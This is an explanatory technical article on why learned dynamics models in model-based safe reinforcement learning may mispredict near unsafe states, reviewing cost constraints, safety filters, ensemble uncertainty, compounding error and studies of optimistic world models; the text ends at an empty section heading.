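# Errors of learned dynamics models near unsafe states in model-based safe reinforcement learning

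## How does a model-based agent judge whether a plan is safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent receives when it does something dangerous, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Some agents also learn a model of their environment, a neural network that predicts what an action will lead to. Such a model-based agent can compare plans before trying any of them, and predicted collisions do no damage. But the agent can only keep the *predicted* cost under the limit, and the prediction may be wrong. Errors near unsafe states are especially harmful, because a small error in predicting how a robot moves there can lead the model to predict a near miss when the robot would actually collide.

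One example is the Car robot in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely, and it steers by driving the two at different speeds. In the Goal task, it must reach a marked circle, which then moves to a new place. The robot earns reward for getting closer and for arriving. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, which is a marked patch of floor. The first level has eight hazards placed at random, according to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), and the quickest route to the circle may well pass through one. Other tasks have pillars, which incur a cost on contact.

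### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual formal description of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. At time step t the environment is in a state sₜ (the robot's position, heading and speed, and the layout around it). The agent takes an action aₜ (a force on each driven wheel), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. The agent receives a reward r and pays a cost c. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from states. In the standard form, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected return

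Jʳ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to

Jᶜ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

E is the average over the runs the policy would produce, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later steps count less, and d is the cost limit.

The designer must choose the cost limit d. Ji and colleagues set it at 25 per episode, while *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0 on similar tasks. The choice matters because staying within a limit can reduce the return. On the easier Goal task with the Car robot, Ji and colleagues measured a return of 32.57 and a cost of 58.91 for PPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. The best return among their methods that stayed within the limit was 18.49, at a cost of 21.45. None of these methods uses a learned model, so the figures show only how strongly the reward encourages the agent to approach the hazards.

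The limit applies to the average cost, so a single episode can far exceed it. A robot that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20, which complies with a limit of 25. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn against treating an expected-cost limit as a guarantee about every run, since it allows a small number of severe violations. A violation is an event or episode that breaks the constraint in the real environment, so what counts as one depends on how the designer phrased the constraint. Zhao and colleagues argue that many practical constraints, such as a car having to avoid collisions, call for a hard limit at every step instead.

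### What the learned model predicts

To compare plans in advance, the agent needs to know where its actions would take it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the expense of real interaction as the reason for learning a model instead of trying the actions out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used a learned model to match two leading model-free algorithms on a simulated running robot, with 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other.

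Training starts from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state s′. In the simplest case the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average squared prediction error over all N records. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) uses this loss, in essence:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖ (s′ₙ, rₙ) − (ŝ′ₙ, r̂ₙ) ‖²

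The hats mark predictions. The dynamics error is the difference between the model's predicted next state and the real one. Every record has the same weight in the sum, whether the robot was crossing open floor or skidding towards a pillar.

Researchers also call such a network a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that in model-based reinforcement learning the term often means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor. A safe agent also needs a cost, so Wang and colleagues include costs and constraint-related events among the things a world model may predict. When the robot uses a camera, the model usually predicts changes in a latent state, a compact list of numbers that a network computes from the images.

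An agent can get the predicted cost by applying a hand-written rule to the predicted state or by using a learned output. If the model predicts the robot's position, for example, a rule can use simple geometry to check whether that position is inside a hazard, and the cost can be wrong only if the predicted position is wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a learned output in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* because no simple formula over joint angles describes spilled sweets. They labelled camera images of a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles and trained a classifier to recognise spills. Their data held 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 demonstrations of picking up the bag without a spill and 150 with one. A learned output adds a second source of error, because the classifier may be wrong about a future that the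 model predicted correctly.

A plan's imagined cost is the total cost it incurs inside the model, and its realised cost is the total it incurs in the real environment. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will pass a hazard with ten centimetres to spare, but the wheels slip and the robot spends six time steps inside the hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. The imagined cost is 0, the realised cost is 6, and the cost gap, realised minus imagined, is 6. A positive gap means that the model underestimated the danger.

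### Planning and training inside the model

The most direct way to use a model is to plan with it at every step, as Chua and colleagues' agent PETS does. From the current state, a planner samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model for a fixed number of steps, and adds up the predicted reward. It then samples more sequences close to those that scored well. The agent executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. PETS maximises only reward, but a safe planner can add up the predicted cost in the same pass and reject any sequence that exceeds the limit. SafeDreamer is a well-known agent that evaluates both. The wheeled robot would reject routes that the model predicts will cross a hazard and take the fastest of the rest.

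Replanning gives some protection, since each new plan starts from the robot's real position. It helps only while a good option remains, though.

Planning takes computing time at every step. The alternative is to train a policy in advance on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states that the model generates while the policy picks the actions. To bring the limit into training, many methods replace the constrained problem with a single objective,

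Jʳ(π) − λ ( Jᶜ(π) − d ),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. It works as a price on cost. Training raises the price while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy has room to spare, so nobody has to guess the right penalty beforehand.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this method to a robot arm, using a video model that generates future camera frames. For each starting image, the policy proposes 16 trajectories. A learned output predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at every step. A trajectory's cost is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. After each batch, the multiplier changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average predicted cost and the limit, so an average of 0.3 raises the multiplier by 0.005 and an average of 0.1 lowers it by the same amount. In simulation, the share of runs that finished the task without a collision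 was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method. The model was trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions, which is far more failure data than most robots have.

This loop never uses the realised cost. If the model fails to predict a contact, the penalty weight falls when it should rise, and the policy drifts towards the behaviour that the model misjudges.

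### States with no way out

Adding up costs over a short horizon can also miss a violation that is already unavoidable but lies beyond the horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) compares two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit anyone yet, but one can still stop, while the other is too close and too fast to avoid the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The paper defines a violation as a state in a set that the engineer has marked as forbidden, such as contact with the pedestrian. A state is irrecoverable if it is outside that set but every possible sequence of actions leads into it. A state is unsafe if it is either a violation or irrecoverable. The engineer has to specify only the violations, because working out which states are irrecoverable requires knowledge of the dynamics.

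A car travelling at 10 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. A planner that looks only one second ahead can miss the danger until it is too late, so the horizon has to cover the stopping time. If the model has learned this braking rate but the road is wet and the true rate is 4, the car needs 12.5 metres. At 11 metres from a pedestrian, the model predicts a stop with a metre to spare, but the real car is already in an irrecoverable state. Far from any pedestrian, the same error would only make the car stop a little late. Looking further ahead does not fix the error because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, each imperfect prediction becomes the input to the next, and accuracy gets worse.

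In a partly random environment, "every sequence of actions" is too strict a test. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead call a state viable if some policy has a high probability of keeping the system out of failure for a given number of steps, and unviable otherwise.

A latent safety filter puts this idea to work. It is a monitor that checks each action on its way to the motors and replaces the ones that would leave no way out. Nakamura and colleagues train the filter entirely inside a learned model. It rests on a safety value function,

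V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

Here z is the current latent state, and z′ is the one the model predicts after action a. The margin ℓ is positive in safe states and negative in a failure; for the robot and the pillar, it could be the distance between them. The formula takes the smaller of the present margin and the best value that any action can reach next. The next value is defined the same way, so V(z) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the value is negative, *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the system as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". In practice, training adds a discount factor, so the network's learned value only approximates this quantity. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the task policy's proposed action and computes its value. If the value is above a small threshold,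 the action goes through; otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

In a simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a value function signalled a failure before a failure classifier detected it. A robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a sequence known to end in failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent.

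The filter was also tested on a simulated car with a single obstacle, a case simple enough to solve exactly. It wrongly classified only 0.3 per cent of all states as safe, but its model had learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving, which covered the small arena well. When right turns were removed from the training data, the filter erred on the side of caution, classifying states as unsafe when only a right turn would have saved the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the model can wrongly predict a safe future in unfamiliar situations, and the filter then fails to prevent even failures of a kind it has already learned to recognise.

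### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

The agent would benefit from knowing which predictions to distrust. Chua and colleagues separate two reasons why a prediction may be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. For example, a wheel on loose gravel slips by a different amount each time, and more data will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A robot that has never driven on gravel cannot predict how far it will slide, but a few hours of practice would teach it the typical range.

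A single network can represent the first kind of uncertainty by predicting a mean and a variance instead of a single value. This variance doesn't reliably measure the second kind, epistemic uncertainty, because it can take any value far from the training data, as Chua and colleagues note. They therefore train an ensemble of five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The networks agree where data is plentiful, because they fit much the same data, but can disagree where it is scarce. The spread between their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. PETS carries this uncertainty through a plan by simulating many copies of the robot. In one version, each copy sticks to one network throughout, so differences between the networks affect where the copies end up. Eisele and colleagues use the same kind of signal in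 a safety filter, which has to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain.

Disagreement between the networks is an estimate of the model's error that the agent can compute from the model alone. Measuring the actual error requires a comparison with the real environment, and neither quantity measures how dangerous a state is. A robot may be uncertain about an empty corner where nothing can go wrong, while its five networks may agree on a wrong prediction of how well its tyres grip beside a pillar.

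### Missing and underestimated hazards

A robot with a perfectly accurate model can still do damage if nobody specified that damage as a cost. Wang and colleagues distinguish this case from prediction errors. A hazard is missing when it is not in the reward, cost or constraint the agent uses to evaluate its plans. It is underestimated when the designers specified it, but the predicted state or cost makes it look smaller than it is, or absent. Suppose a vase stands on the robot's route and the cost counts only hazards on the floor. The robot may predict that it will knock the vase over and do so anyway, so better predictions would not help. If the cost does cover vases but the model wrongly predicts that the robot will squeeze past, rewriting the cost would not prevent the collision.

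The distinction between a missing hazard and an underestimated one blurs when the cost is itself a learned output. If a classifier's training images include no broken vases, it gives a broken vase a low cost, and one could describe this as a hazard nobody specified or as one the network failed to recognise. The distinction is clear when the cost comes from a written rule. If the rule omits a hazard, the imagined and realised costs are both zero even when the vase breaks, so comparing them does not reveal the hazard. An underestimated hazard leaves a positive cost gap, which anyone can measure once the robot has driven the route. Dynamics errors near unsafe states produce underestimated hazards, but a collision alone does not prove that the model was at fault. Wang and colleagues stress that the planner may have ignored a risk the model predicted correctly, or the motors may have carried out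 a sound plan too late, and that only a record of the predictions, the chosen action and the executed action can settle which happened.

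## Why might a learned model be least accurate near danger?

A learned model may be less accurate near danger for four reasons. First, a careful agent records few dangerous situations. Second, the training loss is an average, so those few situations have little effect on it. Third, collisions, falls and skids change the motion abruptly, and neural networks fit abrupt changes badly. Fourth, many episodes end at the violation, so the recordings don't include what follows. None of these reasons applies to every task, so the claim that models are least accurate near danger is a hypothesis that needs to be tested with measurements. The answer matters for design because errors of about the same size everywhere would be easier to manage, since a designer could add a fixed safety margin around every hazard.

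### Few visits to dangerous states

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic loop of the field. The agent finds the best policy that stays within the cost limit inside its model, collects data with that policy in the real environment, and retrains the model on all the data collected so far. The policy therefore determines what data the model learns from. If the policy keeps well away from pillars, a million recorded steps may include only a handful near a pillar.

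In the tabular case, where the environment has a finite number of states and actions, a formula relates the error to the number of visits. The agent can estimate each transition probability by counting: if an action led from square A to square B in 30 of 40 attempts, the estimate is 0.75. Ma and colleagues bound the error of these estimates for a state s and an action a by

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) · ln( 4 |S| |A| / δ ) ).

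Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the data, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Only n differs between pairs, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the bound is 2.2 for a pair the agent has seen 25 times and 0.11 for a pair it has seen 10,000 times. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, which cannot exceed 2, so a bound of 2.2 gives no information about it. Ma and colleagues use this bound as a penalty on predicted cost.

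The actual error may be far below the bound. If the environment has no randomness, one visit is enough to learn a transition exactly. Neural networks can also generalise from similar states. In the Goal task, the robot rolls across a hazard just as it would across open floor. A model trained on open-floor motion can therefore predict motion inside a hazard the robot has never entered, but that training does not help it predict a collision with a pillar.

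In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared agents with different access to data. All of them used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned latent model. One agent collected its own experience. Two others learned only from that agent's recordings, one drawing on the complete set from the start and the other receiving the same batches in the original order. In a simple maze, only the agent that collected its own data reached the goal. The places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the recordings, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the other agents' routes, and its model's loss stayed low throughout. The other agents strayed into places the recordings barely covered, where the loss was higher. The maze contains no hazards, so the experiment links poor coverage to error but cannot show that coverage is poor near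 danger.

The training data may even cover dangerous states less well as training goes on. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, point out that a four-legged robot falls less often as its policy improves, so safe examples make up more of its recent data and their network can forget earlier kinds of failure. That network predicts whether the robot will stay up over the next few steps and doesn't model the dynamics, but *Look Before You Leap* (2021) raises the same concern about a model-based agent that constantly replaces old samples in its memory with new ones. Both methods store unsafe samples separately and keep training on them.

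Recordings of skilled operators also contain few failures. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that closes its gripper slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. The movement looks much like a successful grasp, so a model trained mostly on successes may predict that the object will rise too. The paper calls this tendency success bias.

### Rare transitions in an average loss

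Even when the data do include dangerous transitions, they may have little influence on training, because the usual loss gives every transition the same weight. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of transitions lie near a hazard and have an average squared error of 0.5, while the rest have an average of 0.01. The mean is

0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.00100 + 0.00998 ≈ 0.011.

Predictions near the hazard are 50 times worse than those elsewhere. But eliminating their error would cut the loss by only about 9 per cent, while a 20 per cent improvement everywhere else would cut it by about 18 per cent. If the network is too small or the training too short to achieve both, minimising the loss favours the improvement on open floor. An engineer who picks the model with the lowest average loss would also pick the one with that improvement.

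The example assumes that 0.5 and 0.01 are already squared errors. If they were distances, their squares would be 0.25 and 0.0001, and the hazard would account for 83 per cent of the loss. Squaring therefore puts strong pressure on training to reduce very large errors, even rare ones. Moderate errors are more likely to remain, and an error of a few centimetres beside a pillar can cause a collision. The problem also disappears if the network has enough capacity and training time to fit all the data well, or if the designers give rare transitions more weight.

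Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TacPAC*, measured a similar imbalance on a real robot arm with touch sensors in its gripper. The tasks included plugging in a charger and moving potato chips without breaking them. Frames in which contact changed made up 4.9 per cent of all frames and 18.6 per cent of the total change in the touch images. On average, these frames changed nearly four times as much as the average frame, but more than 80 per cent of the change still occurred in other frames. Contact was the purpose of these tasks, so the figures show how rare decisive moments can be but do not measure hazards in particular. Liu and colleagues add that a prediction loss does not weight differences by how much they matter to the outcome, so a small misalignment that ruins a grasp may barely change the loss.

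A finished model's average error can also mislead the people testing it. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for valid starting conditions under which a fixed model predicts badly. On a block-pushing task with 12,016 candidate conditions and 64 tries per run, random search found an error above a set threshold in 10.9 per cent of runs. A search that concentrated on conditions similar to earlier bad ones found one in 54.7 per cent. In one case from a navigation task, the error in predicted position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. Selected failures on the block-pushing task recurred with new random seeds, so they were not due to chance. However, the search looked for large errors whether or not the situation was dangerous or common.

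Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem if all the data come from the same cautious policy. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, split their recordings into a training set and a validation set, and use the validation errors to bound the model's error in a safety check. They acknowledge that biased sampling can make the model inaccurate. But if the recordings contain almost no hazards, the validation set won't either, and the bound may be too small near hazards, where the safety check relies on it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that a language model writes as program code, where leaving out a rarely used rule hardly changes the program's average accuracy.

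### Abrupt changes in motion

A robot one millimetre short of a wall can keep rolling on the next step, while one a millimetre further forward hits it. A plot of the robot's next velocity against its current position therefore has a near-vertical drop at the wall. Standard training tends to find the smoothest curve that fits the data, which turns the drop into a slope. The model then predicts gradual slowing on both sides of this drop, where the real robot either rolls on freely or stops abruptly.

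Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, isolated this effect by changing only the stiffness of the ground. In their simplest test, a point falls onto springy ground, and a network predicts its velocity one second later from its initial velocity. They trained 100 networks on soft ground and 100 on ground 25 times as stiff, each with 20 noisy examples. The mean squared error against the true dynamics was 413 per cent higher on the stiff ground.

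They then simulated throws of a ten-centimetre cube. Every throw ended with the cube hitting the floor and coming to rest, so the networks had many impacts to learn from. On the softer floors, going from 50 to 5,000 throws reduced the gap between training and test error by a factor of more than 100. On the hardest floor, the same increase reduced it by a factor of less than 10. When predicting about a third of a second ahead, networks trained on 5,000 throws on the hard floor did worse than those trained on 50 on the soft one. Even the hardest floor let the cube sink in by 12 millimetres, so real collisions are more abrupt.

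Some of this error comes from measurement noise rather than the network. Small measurement errors matter more when the floor is hard, and even the exact simulator mispredicted the impacts when started from the noisy measurements. This noise accounted for roughly half of the training error on the hard floor.

*Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that imitate physics simulators. The errors were concentrated at the moving front of a chemical reaction and at sharp boundaries in a gas flow, and stayed small in the smooth regions between them. For a simulated ball bouncing inside a box, with gravity and bounciness far outside the training range, the error in the ball's position came mainly from miscounting its collisions with the walls.

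But abrupt motion and danger do not always occur together. A car can drift smoothly across the centre line onto the wrong side of the road, which Thomas and colleagues list as a safety violation. A walking robot's feet strike the ground at every step, usually without harm. If abrupt motion were the only cause of model error, a model could predict the car's violation very accurately but ordinary walking poorly.

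A different kind of model can also handle contact better. In *ContactNets* (2020), a network learns quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distance between two surfaces, and the sudden change in velocity is derived from them. This outperformed a plain network. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson's *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks* (2021) built physical structure into the network and also learned contact from a comparatively small amount of noisy data, though its results suggest that an idealised touch signal was important to this. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) predicts whether a robot hand is touching an object, but not the force. If the safety constraint depends only on whether the robot hits something, a safe agent may not need to predict the force.

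### Episodes that end at a violation

In the simulated locomotion tasks of Thomas and colleagues, a violation such as a fall ends the episode, so the data include the robot losing its balance but no step that begins with the robot on the ground. Similarly, when a human supervisor takes over in time, the data include the rescue but no crash.

A model can make strange predictions about states missing from its training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car has to avoid two forbidden regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the researchers had the model predict a path into that region, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere safe, as if it had jumped there. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat the region as safe to pass through.

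Thomas and colleagues avoid having to predict what happens after a violation. In their method, once a predicted state is in the forbidden set, the simulated robot stays there and receives a fixed penalty at every step, whatever it does. The model therefore only has to predict the path into the violation correctly. Missing data about what follows a violation matter more when the penalty depends on it, for instance on how long a robot stays in a hazard or whether it can get up again. In the Goal task, the episode continues after the robot enters a hazard, so any data that show it entering one also show what happens next.

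### The data-collection dilemma

Data from dangerous states is hard to collect because the obvious way to get more is for the agent to enter those states. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), an agent may have to encounter unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but it would already need complete knowledge of the hazards to avoid every violation. A cost limit above zero is a compromise that permits some violations during training. Simulators and existing recordings of failures are other ways around the problem.

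Ordinary trial and error can correct a model that underestimates danger, but only after the agent has suffered the consequences. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot will fit through a gap between two pillars. The robot tries, hits a pillar and records the collision, and the next round of training can then correct the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the gap is too narrow, the robot never tries it, so the mistake remains, and the only loss is a longer route.

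In experiments by Chen and colleagues, such mistakes did no damage, and correcting them improved performance. An agent trained only on recordings matched the original agent's performance after collecting new experience equal to 6 per cent of its dataset. The researchers also found that expert demonstrations were not enough on their own, and they recommend adding data from agents that explore. Near a cliff edge, collecting either the corrective or the exploratory data could destroy a robot.

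### How errors grow along a plan

*SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling small drones, points out that after the first step of a plan, the model makes every prediction from a state that its earlier errors have shifted away from the real one.

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states, known as the Lipschitz constant. At each step the existing error grows by a factor of at most L and the model adds a new error of at most ε, so

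eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε.

The prediction starts from the true state, with e₀ = 0, which gives the bound that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves:

eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and a plan of ten steps, the bound is 10 centimetres if L is 1 and 26 centimetres if L is 1.2. If L is 0.8, so that the system pulls nearby paths together, the bound is about 4.5 centimetres and would never exceed 5, however long the plan. A low one-step error therefore does not guarantee a good plan. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) makes the same point with a similar proof.

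Errors compound everywhere, so compounding alone doesn't make a model less accurate near danger. But small errors made on open floor can grow large by the time the predicted robot reaches a pillar. The model may then miss the collision even if it has learned perfectly what happens on contact. Contact can also make errors grow much faster. Parmar and colleagues show two blocks that land on a corner at almost the same angle, yet one topples left and the other right. Where the dynamics are discontinuous, no finite L exists, so the formula puts no limit on the error.

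The bound also assumes that ε holds in every state along the predicted path. As the path drifts, it may enter states that the recordings do not cover, where the one-step error is larger. Shorter plans reduce error growth, but the robot's stopping time limits how short they can be. Another option is to train models that predict each future step directly from the present. According to *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), this avoids part of the compounding.

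### What the hypothesis predicts

If missing data are the main cause, a model's errors near failures should fall once the training set includes failures. If the averaging is the main cause, the errors should also fall when training uses the same failures more often. If abrupt dynamics are the main cause, adding more failures would reduce the errors, but only slowly, as on Parmar and colleagues' hard floor.

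The hypothesis may not hold for obstacles that the agent often passes closely. A warehouse robot that works between shelves records thousands of transitions within centimetres of them, and may predict its motion there better than in an empty hall it rarely visits. It may also drive more slowly between the shelves, making its next position easier to predict. Some safe agents also keep entering hazards. In Ji and colleagues' Car test, the best method that stayed within the limit still used up most of it, so its recordings would contain many hazard entries. A fair test therefore has to measure both the model's errors in each kind of dangerous state and how often the training data include that kind of state.

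## Do measurements show worse predictions near failures?

Several studies have found that learned models predict failures worse than successes, sometimes much worse. Most of them tested robot arms that pick up, carry or insert objects, and counted any uncompleted task as a failure. Task failure is only a proxy for an unsafe state, because a robot can fail to grasp a cup without harming anything, or hit someone's hand and still deliver the cup. Still, missed grasps and drops, like collisions, are rare in recordings of skilled operators and depend on contact. These studies can therefore test the proposed causes of error near danger, but they cannot show how large that error is near a real hazard.

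### Failing actions with high predicted success

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurement in *World Models Dream of Success*. They mainly studied Cosmos Policy, a video model that other researchers had adapted to control robot arms. From camera images, it generates a sequence of 16 actions, the images that should follow, and a value, a number that is higher when success looks likely and near. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

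To obtain failures, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a certain moment on. The robot might grip too weakly, let go too early, tilt its wrist or overshoot the object, each to a varying degree. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator to get the true outcome. In the test set, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

The released model gave values above 0.5, which the researchers counted as predictions of success, to 79 per cent of the failing sequences but only 69.5 per cent of the successful ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.497. Guessing would score 0.5.

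The threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, because the value shrinks by 1 per cent for every step before success. Even a guaranteed success 69 steps away would score just under 0.5. A fairer comparison keeps the starting image fixed and changes only the actions. The model's average value was 0.603 for the original actions, which succeeded, and 0.601 for the failing ones, so changing the actions made almost no difference to the value.

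Performance varied with the kind of failure. For a version with some extra training on the official data, AUROC was 0.88 for overshooting the object but 0.45 for a weak grip and 0.41 for a tilted wrist. An overshoot is visible in the arm's path, but a weak grip may look normal until the object slips. Some slips may happen after the 16 actions end, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the short horizon limits which consequences the model can show.

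On the same tasks, the robot succeeded in 98.4 per cent of 500 episodes. It probably did not rely on the failure predictions, because Cosmos Policy learned its actions from demonstrations and can execute them without comparing their values. When Xu and colleagues had a robot choose the highest-valued of several candidate actions in simulated household tasks, they found no statistically significant gain. When they improved the failure predictions by further training, average success across four groups of LIBERO tasks barely changed, from 96.8 to 96.55 per cent. The released policy already failed rarely, in 238 of 8,000 episodes with some randomness in its actions. Prediction errors matter more for a constrained planner, which uses the model's predictions to decide which plans to reject.

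### Successes that happen only in the predicted video

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same error in predicted video. It tested 12 configurations of video models with six kinds of altered action, and Xu and colleagues later reused these kinds of action. It defines optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which the predicted video shows success, and the failure-preservation score as the remaining share, in per cent. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2, so the lowest-scoring models predicted success for about 87 per cent of the failing actions. AI judges scored the videos and agreed with human experts in more than 85 per cent of held-out cases.

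Further training on mostly successful recordings made one model, DreamDojo, worse at predicting failures. When the version with 2 billion parameters was given actions that should succeed, 14 per cent of its videos showed the task completed. This rose to 92 per cent after training on recordings of a humanoid robot, but the model's failure-preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. A version seven times as large scored lower, at 12.8 both before and after the same training.

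Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail, without running them. Xu and colleagues' simulations suggest that this assumption is risky. Even at the strongest setting, only 158 of their 336 altered sequences failed, and a slip while carrying the object caused a failure in 5 of 56. The robots and tasks differed, so these rates may not apply to *MiraBench*, but some of the predicted successes it counts as optimistic may have been correct.

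*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using more than 500 recorded clips of a real robot arm run by over 20 policies. People sorted the clips by what happened. The model received the start of each clip and the robot's actual actions, and the researchers compared its predicted images with the recorded ones. The table gives the results in LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better). "Play" means that the robot tried varied instructions on its own, without aiming for clean successes.

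| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |

By this measure, the model trained on demonstrations predicted missed grasps slightly better than successful ones. But when the researchers watched the videos, they found that "hallucinated success" was the most common error of the models trained on human data. Both findings can be true because a missed grasp and a successful one differ mainly in the few pixels that show the object. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that prediction accuracy alone does not establish relevance to a safety claim.

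Replacing six hours of demonstrations with six hours of play hardly changed the error on successes, but reduced it by about 17 per cent on missed grasps and 14 per cent on collisions. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from its content, as expected under the coverage explanation. Yin and colleagues also gradually shifted training towards rare interactions so that common events would dominate less. This lowered the collision error from 0.076 to 0.072 but raised the missed-grasp error from 0.064 to 0.066. They call the benefit substantial, but measured by LPIPS it was much smaller than the benefit of switching to play data.

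The better video also helped the model predict how often a policy would fail. Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies on the real robot and inside the model. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88 for the model trained on robot play, higher than for the models trained on human data. Recordings of people playing freely with the objects gave the worst results, often with blurry predictions, so varied data helped only when it resembled what the policies would do.

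### Why low optimism proves little

A model can score well on failures by predicting failure for everything. In LIBERO-10, another group of tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, the released model gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5 per cent of failing sequences, but also to only 0.3 per cent of successful ones. A robot that rejected every action with a value of 0.5 or less would have rejected almost every good one. The model's AUROC was 0.479, no better than guessing.

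The low optimism on LIBERO-10 probably reflects the length of its tasks and may have nothing to do with recognising failures. The value is defined so that an action leading to success many steps later receives a low value, even when the model predicts success with certainty.

Xu and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They trained a model on altered sequences and labelled all of them as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, the model's optimism was 10.3 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for a model trained with correct labels. But the average value it assigned to successful actions dropped to 0.147. On new sequences, the average difference in value between successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 with correct labels.

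The *MiraBench* scores should be read with the same caution. Wan 2.1 had the highest failure-preservation score, 87.2, but Yang and colleagues warn, based on a pilot study, that its videos may be too poor to show a recognisable success. Similarly, DreamDojo's score may have dropped from 48.7 to 23.1 partly because the model became able to depict success. To show that a model recognises failures, a study must also report the model's errors on successful actions.

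### Adding failures to the training data

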